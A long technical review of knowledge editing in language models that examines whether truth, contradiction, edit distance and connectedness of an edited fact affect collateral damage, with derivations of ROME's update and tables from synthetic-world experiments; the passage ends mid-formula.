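# Does the Content of an Edit Determine the Damage? Counterfactual, Contradicting and Well-Connected Facts in Knowledge Editing

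## What is edited, what is damaged, and how the two could be linked

Knowledge editing means changing a fact that a language model has stored by altering the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. Developers want to do this because models contain errors and facts go out of date. But an edit aimed at one fact often damages other facts, and sometimes unrelated abilities such as arithmetic or summarising. It is much less clear whether the damage depends on which fact the developer edits. An edit might do more harm if it inserts a falsehood rather than a truth, if it contradicts something the model already holds rather than adding something new, or if it concerns France rather than a French village.

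### One edit and its surroundings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, give the example of an edit that changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. Researchers write the original fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (France, capital, Paris), and the edit replaces only the object. To test whether a model already holds a triple, they prompt it with the subject and relation ("The capital of France is") and check whether it outputs the object.

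After the edit, some answers should change. The capital should be Lyon however the question is worded, and the river that runs through the French capital should be the Rhône instead of the Seine. Most answers should stay the same. Madrid is still the capital of Spain, France still uses the euro, and the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris. The edited model can get any of these wrong. It might give Lyon as the capital of Spain too, produce the word Lyon over and over, or get worse at arithmetic.

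Some facts fall in a grey area between the two. For example, the edit doesn't settle whether the French parliament now sits in Lyon. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) points out the same difficulty in a basketball example, where an edit changes the winner of the 1998 most-valuable-player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether Miller should now have played for Jordan's team. A fair test of damage has to avoid such questions.

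The changes that should follow from an edit are called ripple effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define them as the set of triples that a model must add, alter or drop to match the world after the edit, and they call the size of that set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and possibly the city's language, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling changes little else. Four of their six tests check whether the model makes the changes that follow from the edit, such as listing Prince as a sibling of the new sibling. The other two check whether the model keeps facts that the edit should not affect: Prince's existing siblings in one test and the identity of his mother in the other.

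Only a failure on those last two is collateral damage, the loss of something the edit was not meant to change. Missed ripple effects are a separate fault, since if an edit changed only one answer, the model would miss every ripple effect but have no collateral damage. The distinction matters when comparing famous and obscure entities, because edits to famous entities tend to be more severe and so have more ripple effects to miss. A score that mixes the two faults would make those edits look destructive even if the model had lost nothing.

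### Ways to make the edit

The simplest way to edit a fact is fine-tuning, which is further training. The developer writes sentences, or questions and answers, that state the new fact, then trains the model on them by gradient descent (many small weight adjustments, each of which lowers the prediction error) until it produces the fact. LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices. Zhang and colleagues use LoRA with 150 question-and-answer pairs for each new fact, plus 500 pairs on distant or unrelated topics to limit overfitting.

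ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, computes the weight change directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table, where a vector representing the subject (the key) retrieves a vector representing what the model has stored about it (the value). To edit France, ROME gets the key by running the model on short texts that end in "France". It then searches for a value that makes the model answer Lyon, penalizing values that change how the model completes "France is a". Finally, it solves for the weight change that ties the key to this value while interfering as little as possible with the other pairs in the table.

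ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which builds on ROME. MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. The paper's definition of a batch excludes requests that give the same subject and relation different objects, such as both Lyon and Marseille as the capital of France. A batch can still contain edits that imply contradictory facts.

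MEMIT has to trade off error on the facts it writes against error on the facts it should preserve. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by removing every component of the weight change that would act on the keys of preserved knowledge, so that in theory the layer's output for those keys does not change. This guarantee depends on how well the sampled keys represent what the model knows, since nobody has a complete list. The usual sample is 100,000 random triples from Wikipedia. In practice, the method also allows changes along directions where those keys are weak but not strictly absent.

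A model edited with any of these methods may still store the old answer even when it gives the new one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact but leave it in the weights.

### Measuring the damage

Locality (many papers say specificity) is the share of untargeted answers that stay the same after an edit. How much damage it detects depends on the questions used. In CounterFact, the benchmark of false facts that Meng and colleagues published with ROME, the questions are about neighbours, meaning subjects that shared the old object. If the edit moves Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, the neighbours are other things in Seattle, and the edited model passes on each one if it still gives Seattle a higher probability than Paris. This test is lenient, because a model that now places the neighbour in Chicago can pass.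 An older question-answering benchmark, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), uses one unrelated fact, chosen at random, for each edit. Meng and colleagues warned in the ROME paper that the zsRE score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because damage tends to fall on related subjects, which a random choice will rarely include.

Flip rate counts only losses. Zhang and colleagues arrange facts in a graph, link any two that share an entity, and sample up to 30 facts at each distance *d* from the edited one, from one link to five. They discard the facts that the model got wrong beforehand and compute

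FR_d = F_d / C_d

where C_d is the number of facts that remain and F_d the number of those that the model gets wrong after the update. An error that turns into a different error lowers locality but leaves the flip rate alone. The measure has its own trap, though. "Paris is the capital of which country?" lies close to the edit, and a model that no longer answers France has drawn the right conclusion. Unless the experimenter removes such questions, a ripple effect enters the count as damage.

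Neither measure can show whether a model has lost a few connected facts or deteriorated more generally. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also asked every updated model 50 unrelated factual questions. Others use general benchmarks. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used eight tasks, including grade-school mathematics, dialogue, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Holmov and colleagues measure perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Current practice combines several of these measures. *EngramEdit* (2026) pairs CounterFact's neighbour questions with a separate set of general tasks, and *FisherEdit* (2026) applies edits in batches of 100 to the same model without resetting it, then runs five general benchmarks.

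### Four properties of the edited fact

The "content" of an edit may refer to truth, contradiction, distance or connectedness. Whether each of these affects the damage is a separate question, but a single benchmark can vary several of them together.

The most obvious property of an edit is whether the new fact is true. A corrective edit replaces a model's wrong answer with the right one, while a counterfactual edit, such as Paris to Lyon, replaces a truth with a falsehood. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that experimenters often use false facts because unedited models often already give the correct answer a high score, so a test on true facts can credit the editing method with knowledge the model already had. But using false facts makes it hard to separate the effect of falsehood from that of other properties, because CounterFact's facts also start out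 improbable and replace an answer that the model may well hold. Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's name whether the edits are true. *EngramEdit* uses zsRE edits that request the factual answer, whereas Gu and colleagues describe zsRE's targets as plausible alternatives sampled from another model's predictions.

Whether a fact contradicts stored knowledge depends on what the model has stored, not on whether the fact is true. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) sorts incoming facts into familiar (the model already holds them), novel (it holds nothing about them) and dissonant (they conflict with something it holds). Cohen and colleagues draw a similar line between modifying a fact and injecting one. They add that the relation matters too, since a person can gain a sibling without losing any, but a new date of birth has to replace the old one. An edit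 can also contradict an earlier edit. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a pair in which Marie's husband changes from Pierre to Jacques, and then Jacques's wife changes from Marie to Maurice. MEMIT's rule against conflicting requests would allow both edits because their subjects differ, yet both change whose husband Jacques is.

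Edit distance is how far the new object is from the old one in whatever structure relates them. Nishi and colleagues place artificial entities on a ring and count the steps between them along the shorter way round. Months also form a ring, with February one step from January and July six. Paris, Lyon and London have no such ring, so a researcher must choose a measure of distance before calling Lyon nearer to Paris than London is.

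Connectedness, or degree, is the number of facts in which an entity takes part, and it can be measured for either the subject or the object of an edit. Zhang and colleagues use the in-degree of the original object, which is the number of facts that have it as their object. For the Lyon edit, that means counting the facts whose object is Paris. Cohen and colleagues select popular edits by their subject, here France, and measure popularity by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. An edit's subject and object can differ widely in connectedness. For example, a CounterFact item on the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux has a subject with rather few facts attached and an object, French, with a great many.

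An edit can have one of these properties without the others. When Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the update was true but contradicted what was stored in every model that had Sunak in office. The reclassification of Pluto, which Clemente and colleagues use as an example, was also a legitimate change that contradicted what people and texts had long held. The same researchers generated facts about invented people, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", which is not true but contradicts no stored fact about Myrthil. Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami contradicts what is stored in a model trained before it and is familiar to one trained afterwards. Someone who falsifies the month of a festival can choose the next month or one at the opposite end of the year. Both edits are false and contradict the same stored date, but they differ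 in their distance from it.

### When content counts as a cause

If an experiment finds more damage after contradicting updates than after novel ones, the contradiction may be the cause. But perhaps the old answer took longer to dislodge, and any training run of that length would have done as much harm. Similarly, a distant object may need a larger change to the weights than a near one, and a large change may be harmful whatever it encodes. The vectors that represent a famous entity may also serve many facts at once, so that changing them affects more of what the model knows. In that case, the content itself would be partly responsible. Content drives the damage only if the difference remains when the rest of the experiment is equal, so any study of the question should be checked for whether it controls for factors such as training length and the size of the weight change.

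- Were the weight changes equally large? Gu and colleagues blame the loss of general abilities on edits that move the weights too far.
- Did training last equally long? In full fine-tuning, Clemente and colleagues needed twice as many passes through the data for contradicting facts as for new ones.
- Did the model receive the same number of edits? Scores on neighbouring facts fall steadily as edits accumulate, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).
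- Did the same method make both kinds of edit? That work also found that ROME erased far more of its own earlier edits than MEMIT did.
- Did both kinds of edit succeed equally often? Success itself varies with content: in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), false commonsense facts took hold better than false facts about rare matters. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by computing damage twice, over all attempted updates and over the successful ones alone.

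An experimenter cannot always meet all of these conditions. If contradicting facts are slower to learn, the same amount of training leaves them less well learned, and training until both kinds are learned means training longer on the contradicting ones. Clemente and colleagues used both approaches, with full fine-tuning until the model had learned the new facts and LoRA with fixed settings. That seems sensible, since a difference that appears in both setups is hard to attribute to either one.

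Update size is harder to handle, because the content of an edit may cause damage through it. ROME's weight change grows with the gap between the old value and the new one, so an edit to a distant answer could be destructive only because the change is large. If so, equalising update size in an experiment removes part of the effect under study. Developers who only want to know which edits to avoid don't need to equalise it, because the larger change comes with the edit. But the claim that contradiction is destructive in itself has to be tested on edits of equal size.

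## What logic and the algebra of weight edits predict

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If language models worked this way, one contradicting edit could ruin everything a model knows. The algebra of ROME instead predicts that the harm to another fact depends on how large a change the edit needs and how similarly the model represents the two facts' subjects.

### The explosion argument

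Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, develop the logical argument. They treat knowledge as a set of propositions, here S, and assume that S is closed under deduction, meaning that it contains everything that follows from it. A model that holds "Tom was born in New York" and "New York is in the US" would also hold "Tom was born in the US". Two definitions pick out the edits that cause trouble:

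- An edit is counterfactual if it implies something that contradicts a proposition in S.
- An edit is non-local if S contains two propositions that the edit does not refute individually, but the edit implies that at least one of them is false.

Here, "counterfactual" means contradicting what the model encodes, although in this field it usually means false. If a model encodes Sunak as prime minister, the fact that Starmer replaced him is counterfactual in this sense, but a falsehood about an invented person is not.

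Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, and S contains "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France". The edit is consistent with either fact alone, since the tower could be in both Tokyo and France if Tokyo were a French city. But the three statements cannot all be true, so the edit is non-local, and it doesn't determine which of the two older facts should be given up.

Liu and colleagues call the facts that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor. The editor first works out what follows from the anchor and the edit together, then deletes every stored proposition that this refutes, and finally adds the edit and draws all the consequences. The procedure works only if nothing that follows from the surviving propositions contradicts anything that follows from the anchor and the edit. Otherwise, according to their "knowledge explosion" theorem, the edited set contains every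 proposition.

If the condition fails, some proposition k follows from the survivors while not-k follows from the anchor and the edit. The edited set includes the survivors, the anchor and the edit, so it contains both k and not-k. k implies that either k is true or Madrid is in Peru. Not-k rules out the first option, so it follows that Madrid is in Peru. The same steps prove any other statement.

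An editor who fixes nothing runs straight into this. The only deletions are of things that the edit refutes by itself, so "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" both survive, and together they contradict the edit. Holding fixed everything that the edit doesn't refute by itself is no better, because the anchor then contains both facts and contradicts the edit from the start. (Strictly, the proof breaks down in this second case. An anchor that contradicts the edit refutes every stored proposition, so the procedure deletes them all and only the consequences of the edit remain. The result is total loss instead of explosion.)

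An anchor that works always exists, and Liu and colleagues show how to build one by going through the stored facts in some order and keeping each one that is compatible with the edit and with those already kept. Logic therefore guarantees a consistent outcome, but which one depends on the order. If "Tokyo is in Japan" comes first, the tower ends up in Japan, and if "the Eiffel Tower is in France" comes first, Tokyo is no longer in Japan.

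### Why networks do not explode

The theorem depends on closure, which Liu and colleagues admit "may be only approximately true in current LLMs". Even that seems too strong for edited models, because Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in one direction only. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If an edit does not change even a restatement of the same fact, a contradiction can remain in the weights without spreading.

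Explosion is also impossible under the definition of a language model's knowledge in *EVEDIT*. A model knows a fact if it gives the right answer a probability above a threshold, which is always more than one half, so two conflicting answers to the same prompt cannot both pass. Liu and colleagues therefore expect a contradiction to show up as lost certainty, with both answers falling below the threshold. This hypothesis doesn't follow from the theorem, since the new answer could take over the old one's probability.

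To test it, they took pairs of cities in different countries and asked models which country the first city was in. The models became less certain when the question came after a sentence placing the first city near the second, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. But the "edit" was a sentence in the prompt, and no weights changed. The baseline was the question alone, so a true sentence about a nearby city might also have lowered certainty. The experiment offers evidence about how models reason from strange premises, but little evidence about damage from weight edits.

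The theorem can't predict, even roughly, which edits do more harm. One contradiction is enough for explosion, so an edit to a village would be as destructive as an edit to France, and moving a festival by one month would be as destructive as moving it by six. If experiments find graded differences in damage, something other than explosion must explain them.

### Severity is not damage

Edits can be graded by severity, the number of other facts that should change with them. Cohen and colleagues write this as |R(δ)|, where δ is the edit and R(δ) is the set of its ripple effects. They claim that edits to popular entities are generally more severe, because such entities take part in more facts. They did not measure severity directly, but in their benchmark, RippleEdits, a popular subject has 115 triples in the Wikidata knowledge base on average, against 13 for a randomly chosen one. Most of those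 triples would stay the same after any single edit, though, as Rome's founding date would if an edit moved the city from Italy to France.

The definition of severity does not imply that a more severe edit will do more damage. Severity depends on the edit and the facts around it, so it is the same for ROME as for fine-tuning and can be worked out before any weights change. Damage depends on how the weight change affects answers outside R(δ). Cohen and colleagues found that, for popular entities, models kept existing answers better but made fewer of the changes that should follow from an edit.

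The severity of an edit also depends on the anchor, the fact we hold fixed. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo and Tokyo stays in Japan, the tower is now in Japan and a modest number of facts change. If the tower stays in France instead, Tokyo becomes French, which also changes the country of every Tokyo university, the seat of the Japanese government and much else.

### How ROME's weight change reaches other facts

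To see how an edit could harm facts that it has no logical connection to, it helps to derive ROME's weight change. The derivation uses these symbols:

- W is the layer's weight matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it. Multiplying W by a key gives the corresponding value.
- K is a matrix with the keys of stored facts as its columns, and V holds their values in the same order.
- C = KKᵀ records how large the keys are along each direction and how the directions vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.
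- k∗ is the key of the edited subject and v∗ the value that ROME wants the layer to return for it.
- Λ is a vector to be found.

The steps are as follows.

1. Assume that W fits the stored facts as well as possible, so that it minimises the total squared error of WK − V. Setting the derivative to zero gives WC = VKᵀ.
2. W′ should also fit the stored facts as well as possible, but it has to satisfy W′k∗ = v∗. Minimising the error under this constraint (by the method of Lagrange multipliers) gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.
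3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λk∗ᵀC⁻¹. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it rank one and gives the method its name.
4. Multiplying both sides by k∗ and using W′k∗ = v∗ gives v∗ − Wk∗ = Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). The bracket is a single number, so Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).
5. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by (W′ − W)k, which is

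shift(k) = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the required change, the layer's new target output for the edited subject minus its original output. The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large, so a similarity that most keys share adds little to the overlap.

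Step 1 idealises the layer as a lookup table, which it wasn't trained to be. This affects only whether ROME's change is the best possible one. The shift formula is still exact for the edited layer, given the change ROME actually makes, because the keys come from earlier parts of the network that the edit doesn't change.

A two-dimensional example shows the sizes involved. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, and let k∗ = (1, 0). A key's overlap with k∗ is then its first coordinate. The table gives the size of the shift for two keys, each of length about 1, and two sizes of required change.

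| Key | Overlap | Shift when the required change is 2 | Shift when the required change is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (0.9, 0.436) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The factors multiply, so a small edit can shift a similar key's value more (1.8) than an edit four times as large shifts a dissimilar key's value (1.6). Every shift also lies along the line from the edited subject's old value to its new one. If the overlap is positive, other subjects' values move in the same direction but less far, which would explain how a model edited to give Lyon as France's capital could start giving Lyon as Spain's.

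Whether a shift makes the model's answer wrong depends on how far the correct answer's score exceeded those of the alternatives before the edit, and on how later layers process the altered value. The same shift can therefore change the answer for one fact but not for another that had a larger margin.

### What the formula implies about content

The formula has no term for whether the new fact is true. Suppose someone changes France's capital from Paris to Lyon and then restores exactly the old value. The corrective edit shifts the output for every other key by the same amount as the false edit did, in the opposite direction. If false edits do more harm in practice, then under this formula either they require larger changes, perhaps because the false answers start out less probable, or their subjects' keys overlap more with other keys.

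ROME's update has no separate term for contradiction either. A familiar fact needs almost no change, because the layer already returns a suitable value. A novel fact does need one, because the layer returns some value for every key, even that of a person the model has no facts about, and ROME has to change that value. A contradicting fact might need a larger change than a novel one to outweigh the old answer, but only experiments can show whether it does.

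A more distant edit should do more damage because it requires a larger change, provided that answers far apart in the world also have values far apart in the layer. Nishi and colleagues found that more distant edits distort a model's representations more. The link is weaker for cities, because v∗ is whatever value ROME's search finds that makes the model answer Lyon, and that value need not reflect where Lyon is.

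Connectedness affects damage through overlap between keys, but not equally for subjects and objects. ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject's name, where a left-to-right model has not yet processed the words that follow. "France uses the currency" and "France has the official language" therefore have nearly the same key, so an edit to France's capital shifts the layer's output for both almost as much as for the capital itself. The choice of v∗, which ROME constrains to preserve the general description of France, helps protect those facts, as do later layers that pick out the attribute in question. A subject with more facts has more of them exposed in this way. That would raise the number of damaged facts but not necessarily the flip rate, which measures their share.

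The prediction is weaker for the old object. Other facts that have Paris as their object are about different subjects, which have their own keys. Sharing an object does not enter the formula, so those facts are at risk only if their subjects' keys resemble the key for France. If experiments show more damage when the old object is well connected, overlap between subject keys would not obviously explain it.

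Comparing equally large weight changes for the same subject is the cleanest test the algebra offers. The size of ROME's weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the size of the required change multiplied by a number that depends only on the subject's key. So if two edits to the same subject have weight changes of equal size, they shift the layer's output for any other key by the same amount, whatever the new answers are. Only the direction of the shift can differ, so any remaining difference in damage would have to come from that direction and how later layers respond to it. This doesn't hold for edits to different subjects, because their overlaps with other keys differ even when the weight changes are equally large.

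All of this applies to a single ROME edit. MEMIT changes several layers, and a change in one alters the keys that reach the next. AlphaEdit is designed to make the overlap zero for the keys it protects, so the size of the required change should not matter for those facts. Fine-tuning has no closed formula, but similar inputs probably still receive similar changes.

### Measured overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same shift formula and measure the overlaps in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. They took 128 facts from CounterFact that every model completed correctly, recorded the key at the end of each subject's name, and computed the overlap between every pair of keys.

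Most overlaps were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not, and a few were very large. The overlaps clustered more tightly around zero in larger models and spread out more in later layers than in early ones. A typical ROME edit should therefore barely shift a randomly chosen fact but shift a few facts a lot. Hu and colleagues also note that these shifts add up over successive edits. When they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them.

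It is less clear which facts overlap. Hu and colleagues conclude that the top pairs are closely related in meaning. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, have an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. The researchers infer that an edit making Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky. But Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also have an overlap of 1.00, and in GPT-2 Large the Honda S2000, a car, has an overlap of 0.41 with Windows 2000.

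These pairs look more like coincidences of spelling. Most of the listed names end in the same characters, and the lists come from the lowest layer, where a model has done little to combine a word-piece with the ones before it. GPT-J is an extreme case because it runs attention, the step that brings in earlier words, in parallel with the feed-forward step. Its lowest feed-forward layer receives only the current word-piece, so names with the same final piece get identical keys. This would explain why GPT-J's list drops from exactly 1.00 to 0.13 with no values in between.

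ROME does not edit that layer. Meng and colleagues got the best generalisation from edits around the 18th layer of GPT-2 XL, where the key should reflect the whole name and what the model associates with it. So the measurements show overlap throughout the network, but the lists reveal little about which facts share the risk at the layers where edits are made. Hu and colleagues also did not compare famous entities with obscure ones. It is still unclear whether the keys of well-connected subjects overlap more with those of other subjects.

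### Which answers should have survived?

The algebra describes how far an edit moves an output, but whether that movement is damage depends on what the output should have been. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that for many edits nobody knows what the output should be. They treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should absorb new information, which philosophers have studied for decades without reaching agreement. Information unrelated to existing beliefs is easy to add. When new information contradicts existing beliefs, under the classical theory, AGM, the agent should give up those with the least explanatory power and informational value, but there is no accepted way to decide which those are.

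Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, so there is no correct probability for "Obama is American" to test the model against. Ordinary edits can raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister might live in many other places. David Lewis proposed in 1979 to consider the possible world most similar to the actual one where the edit is true, but it is often unclear which world that is. For an edit that says the moon is made of cheese, it is hard to describe any plausible world at all, because that world would also have to account for the rock the Apollo missions brought back.

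Even modest edits raise two further difficulties. The conclusions a rational agent should draw from new information depend on its other beliefs, so the right result of an edit may differ from one model to another. Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that took this into account. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without the source and context that people would normally use to interpret a claim and decide whether to believe it.

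Liu and colleagues try to supply the missing context by replacing each bare fact with an event. For example, the edit that the British metal band Anaal Nathrakh comes from Philadelphia becomes a description of the band forming in Birmingham and later moving to Philadelphia, which settles what happens to the older fact. They used GPT-3.5 to filter out edits that no future event could bring about, which removed around 7,000 of CounterFact's roughly 21,900 edits. Llama 2 models generally answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt contained an event description than when it contained the bare fact.

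Spelling out the intended result did not prevent damage to the model, however. When Liu and colleagues broke each event into several triples and wrote them into a Llama 2 model with ROME, an automatic score for the naturalness of its text fell from 0.89 to 0.67 after a single event. After an edit saying that the band Anaal Nathrakh had moved, one model repeated the phrase "UK-based Birmingham" 38 times when asked about the band. That response is not reasonable under any theory of belief revision. The philosophical objection is strong for facts close to the edit, where it is debatable what should change, but weak for garbled text or lost arithmetic.

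True and false edits are harder to compare because researchers can look up the facts related to a true update, such as Starmer becoming prime minister, but have to decide for themselves what would follow from a false one. A model may therefore be marked wrong for a defensible answer, especially when the edit concerns a well-connected entity, which has more neighbouring facts to dispute. According to Hase and colleagues, almost all evaluations of editing change true answers to false ones, so this problem affects most published scores.

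Their solution is to build a world in which the right answers exist by construction. They generate sentences from known probabilities, so that, for example, a person who studied at a school of architecture is likely but not certain to be an architect. They train a language model from scratch on these sentences, edit it, and compare its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same data and edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverge from the ideal ones.

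## Experiments on models trained from scratch on artificial facts

Like Hase and colleagues, two other groups designed the data their models learned from. They trained small models only on invented facts, then edited those facts to see what else the edits damaged. One group varied how far the new answer was from the old one, and the other varied how many facts the edited subject had.

### Why invent the facts?

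Nobody has a complete list of what a pretrained model knows, so damage to it can only be measured on a sample of questions. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, call the usual samples (general benchmarks and hand-picked question sets) imperfect proxies. They instead use a program to generate artificial facts and the sentences that express them. In its basic world, 120,000 subjects each have six relations, and each relation takes one of 400 values at random. Each fact is written as three numbers. For example, (125, 2, 48) means that relation 2 of subject 125 has the value 48. A model with 31 million parameters learns about 95% of these facts within a day, and an edit takes minutes.

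Because the values in this world are independent, changing one fact has no logical consequences for the others (no ripple effects). Any other answer that goes from right to wrong after an edit is therefore damage.

Inventing the facts also lets researchers change one property at a time. France has more facts attached to it than a French village does, but it also appears more often in text, and edits to it tend to be more severe, so comparing edits to the two can't show which difference mattered. Spelling can also confound results in real text, as the overlap that Hu and colleagues found between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 suggests. In both experiments below, every name is a single token, so no two names can share an ending.

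The models in these experiments are small and their sentences are strings of codes, so the amount of damage in an artificial world is a poor guide to the amount in a commercial model. The direction of an effect might still carry over, such as whether distant edits do more harm than near ones.

### Edits at different distances

Nishi and colleagues built a world of 2,048 entities and ordered them at random around a ring three times, like three seating plans for the same round table. An entity's neighbours in one ordering reveal nothing about its neighbours in another. Each ordering has eight relations, which specify the entity one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. This gives 24 relations and 49,152 facts in total.

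The training text consists of walks through this world, which alternate between entities and the relations that lead from one entity to the next. Some steps combine two relations, such as three places clockwise and then one back. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on 100 million of these sequences. Before any edit, it recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the plan. It did almost as well on facts it had never seen but could infer, such as who sits to the left of B when the training text stated only that B sits to the right of A. On unseen combinations of two relations, it scored 79% to 94%.

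They then edited one fact at a time with ROME. Some edits were corrective. The others were counterfactual, with the false answer one, two, three or four places from the right one and 25 edits at each distance. To see how far the damage spread, they tested facts in the same plan as the edit, facts in a plan that the editor used as a sample of knowledge to protect, and facts in a plan that it neither edited nor protected. Each plan took each role in turn. The table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points.

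| Facts tested | Corrective edit | False, distance 1 | False, distance 2 | False, distance 3 | False, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited plan | −21.95 | −1.49 | −67.01 | −77.07 | −77.94 |
| Protected plan | −22.64 | −1.91 | −66.70 | −75.49 | −75.42 |
| Third plan | −21.83 | −1.75 | −67.00 | −76.12 | −77.90 |

A single edit at distance four destroyed more than three-quarters of the model's knowledge. The loss was about as large in the two plans unrelated to the edit. No fact in those plans contradicts the edit or should change because of it, so neither ripple effects nor logical conflict can explain the damage there.

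The four kinds of counterfactual edit are equally false and all contradict something the model had learned, but they differ in distance. Damage rose with distance from about 1.5 points to about 78, so neither falsehood nor contradiction is enough to cause serious harm in this world. True edits were not safe either, since the average correction did almost 15 times as much damage to the edited plan as a false edit at distance one.

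Nishi and colleagues say that distant edits do more harm because they make the model's knowledge more inconsistent. This wording is slightly odd, because even a near edit is logically inconsistent. If someone's right-hand neighbour changes from B to C, the edit conflicts with the other relations that describe where B and C sit, whether C was one seat away or four. As the distance grows, the answer has to move further.

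Almost all of the increase in damage comes between distance one and distance two, and distances three and four are nearly the same. This looks more like a threshold than a proportional effect. Even the near falsehoods, at distance one, lowered accuracy on combinations of two relations by 5 to 7 points.

### The puzzle of the corrections

Corrections did more harm than near falsehoods, possibly because they moved the answer further. If so, distance might explain all the differences in damage. Nishi and colleagues don't report how far the model's wrong answers were from the right ones, in the paper or its appendices, but their results with other editing methods offer a way to check. They repeated the same edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, a later method of the same family. The table shows the change in recall for the third plan, which no method edited or protected.

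| Method | Corrective edit | False, distance 1 | False, distance 2 | False, distance 3 | False, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.83 | −1.75 | −67.00 | −76.12 | −77.90 |
| MEMIT | −6.54 | −1.19 | −51.85 | −63.96 | −70.26 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.75 | −0.92 | −47.53 | −59.57 | −66.09 |
| PMET | −2.01 | −0.98 | −43.40 | −44.29 | −52.67 |

Distance alone can't explain the average damage from corrections under both ROME and PMET. If the corrections were a mixture of edits at distances one and two, about 31% would have to be at distance two to produce ROME's average of −21.83, but only about 2% to produce PMET's average of −2.01. Both methods were given the same edits, so the percentage should be the same for both. Allowing for longer distances doesn't resolve the mismatch.

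Something else about the corrected facts must matter, at least under ROME. Perhaps when a model gets a fact wrong, its wrong answer is only slightly more probable than the right one. A correction might then need only a small weight change, even if the two answers are far apart on the ring, and a gentler method might make it with little damage. This is speculation, and checking it would require the size of each weight change and the distance of each correction.

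Comparing methods also weakens the contrast between corrections and near falsehoods, which differ by 20 points under ROME but only one under PMET. The effect of distance among the counterfactual edits holds under every method.

AlphaEdit's result is surprising because the method is supposed to leave protected knowledge alone, yet in the protected plan its edits at distance four still lowered recall by 53.63 points. The model may be too small for this protection to work well. Each token is represented by 24 numbers, and in the standard version of the architecture that Nishi and colleagues adapted, a feed-forward key would have 96. That space has at most 96 mutually perpendicular directions for 2,048 entities to share, so there may be no direction left that an edit could use without affecting other entities' keys.

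### Measuring the distortion

Nishi and colleagues wanted to know how often the model fails and why. When they plotted the model's internal vectors for the entities, the vectors formed rings that matched the seating plans. After a damaging edit, the rings were crumpled or gone, which the researchers call representation shattering.

To put a number on this, they measure the Euclidean distance between the vectors of every pair of entities before the edit and put the results in a matrix D∅. They do the same after the edit to get D∗, then compute

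R(D∗) = ‖D∗ − D∅‖ / ‖D∅‖

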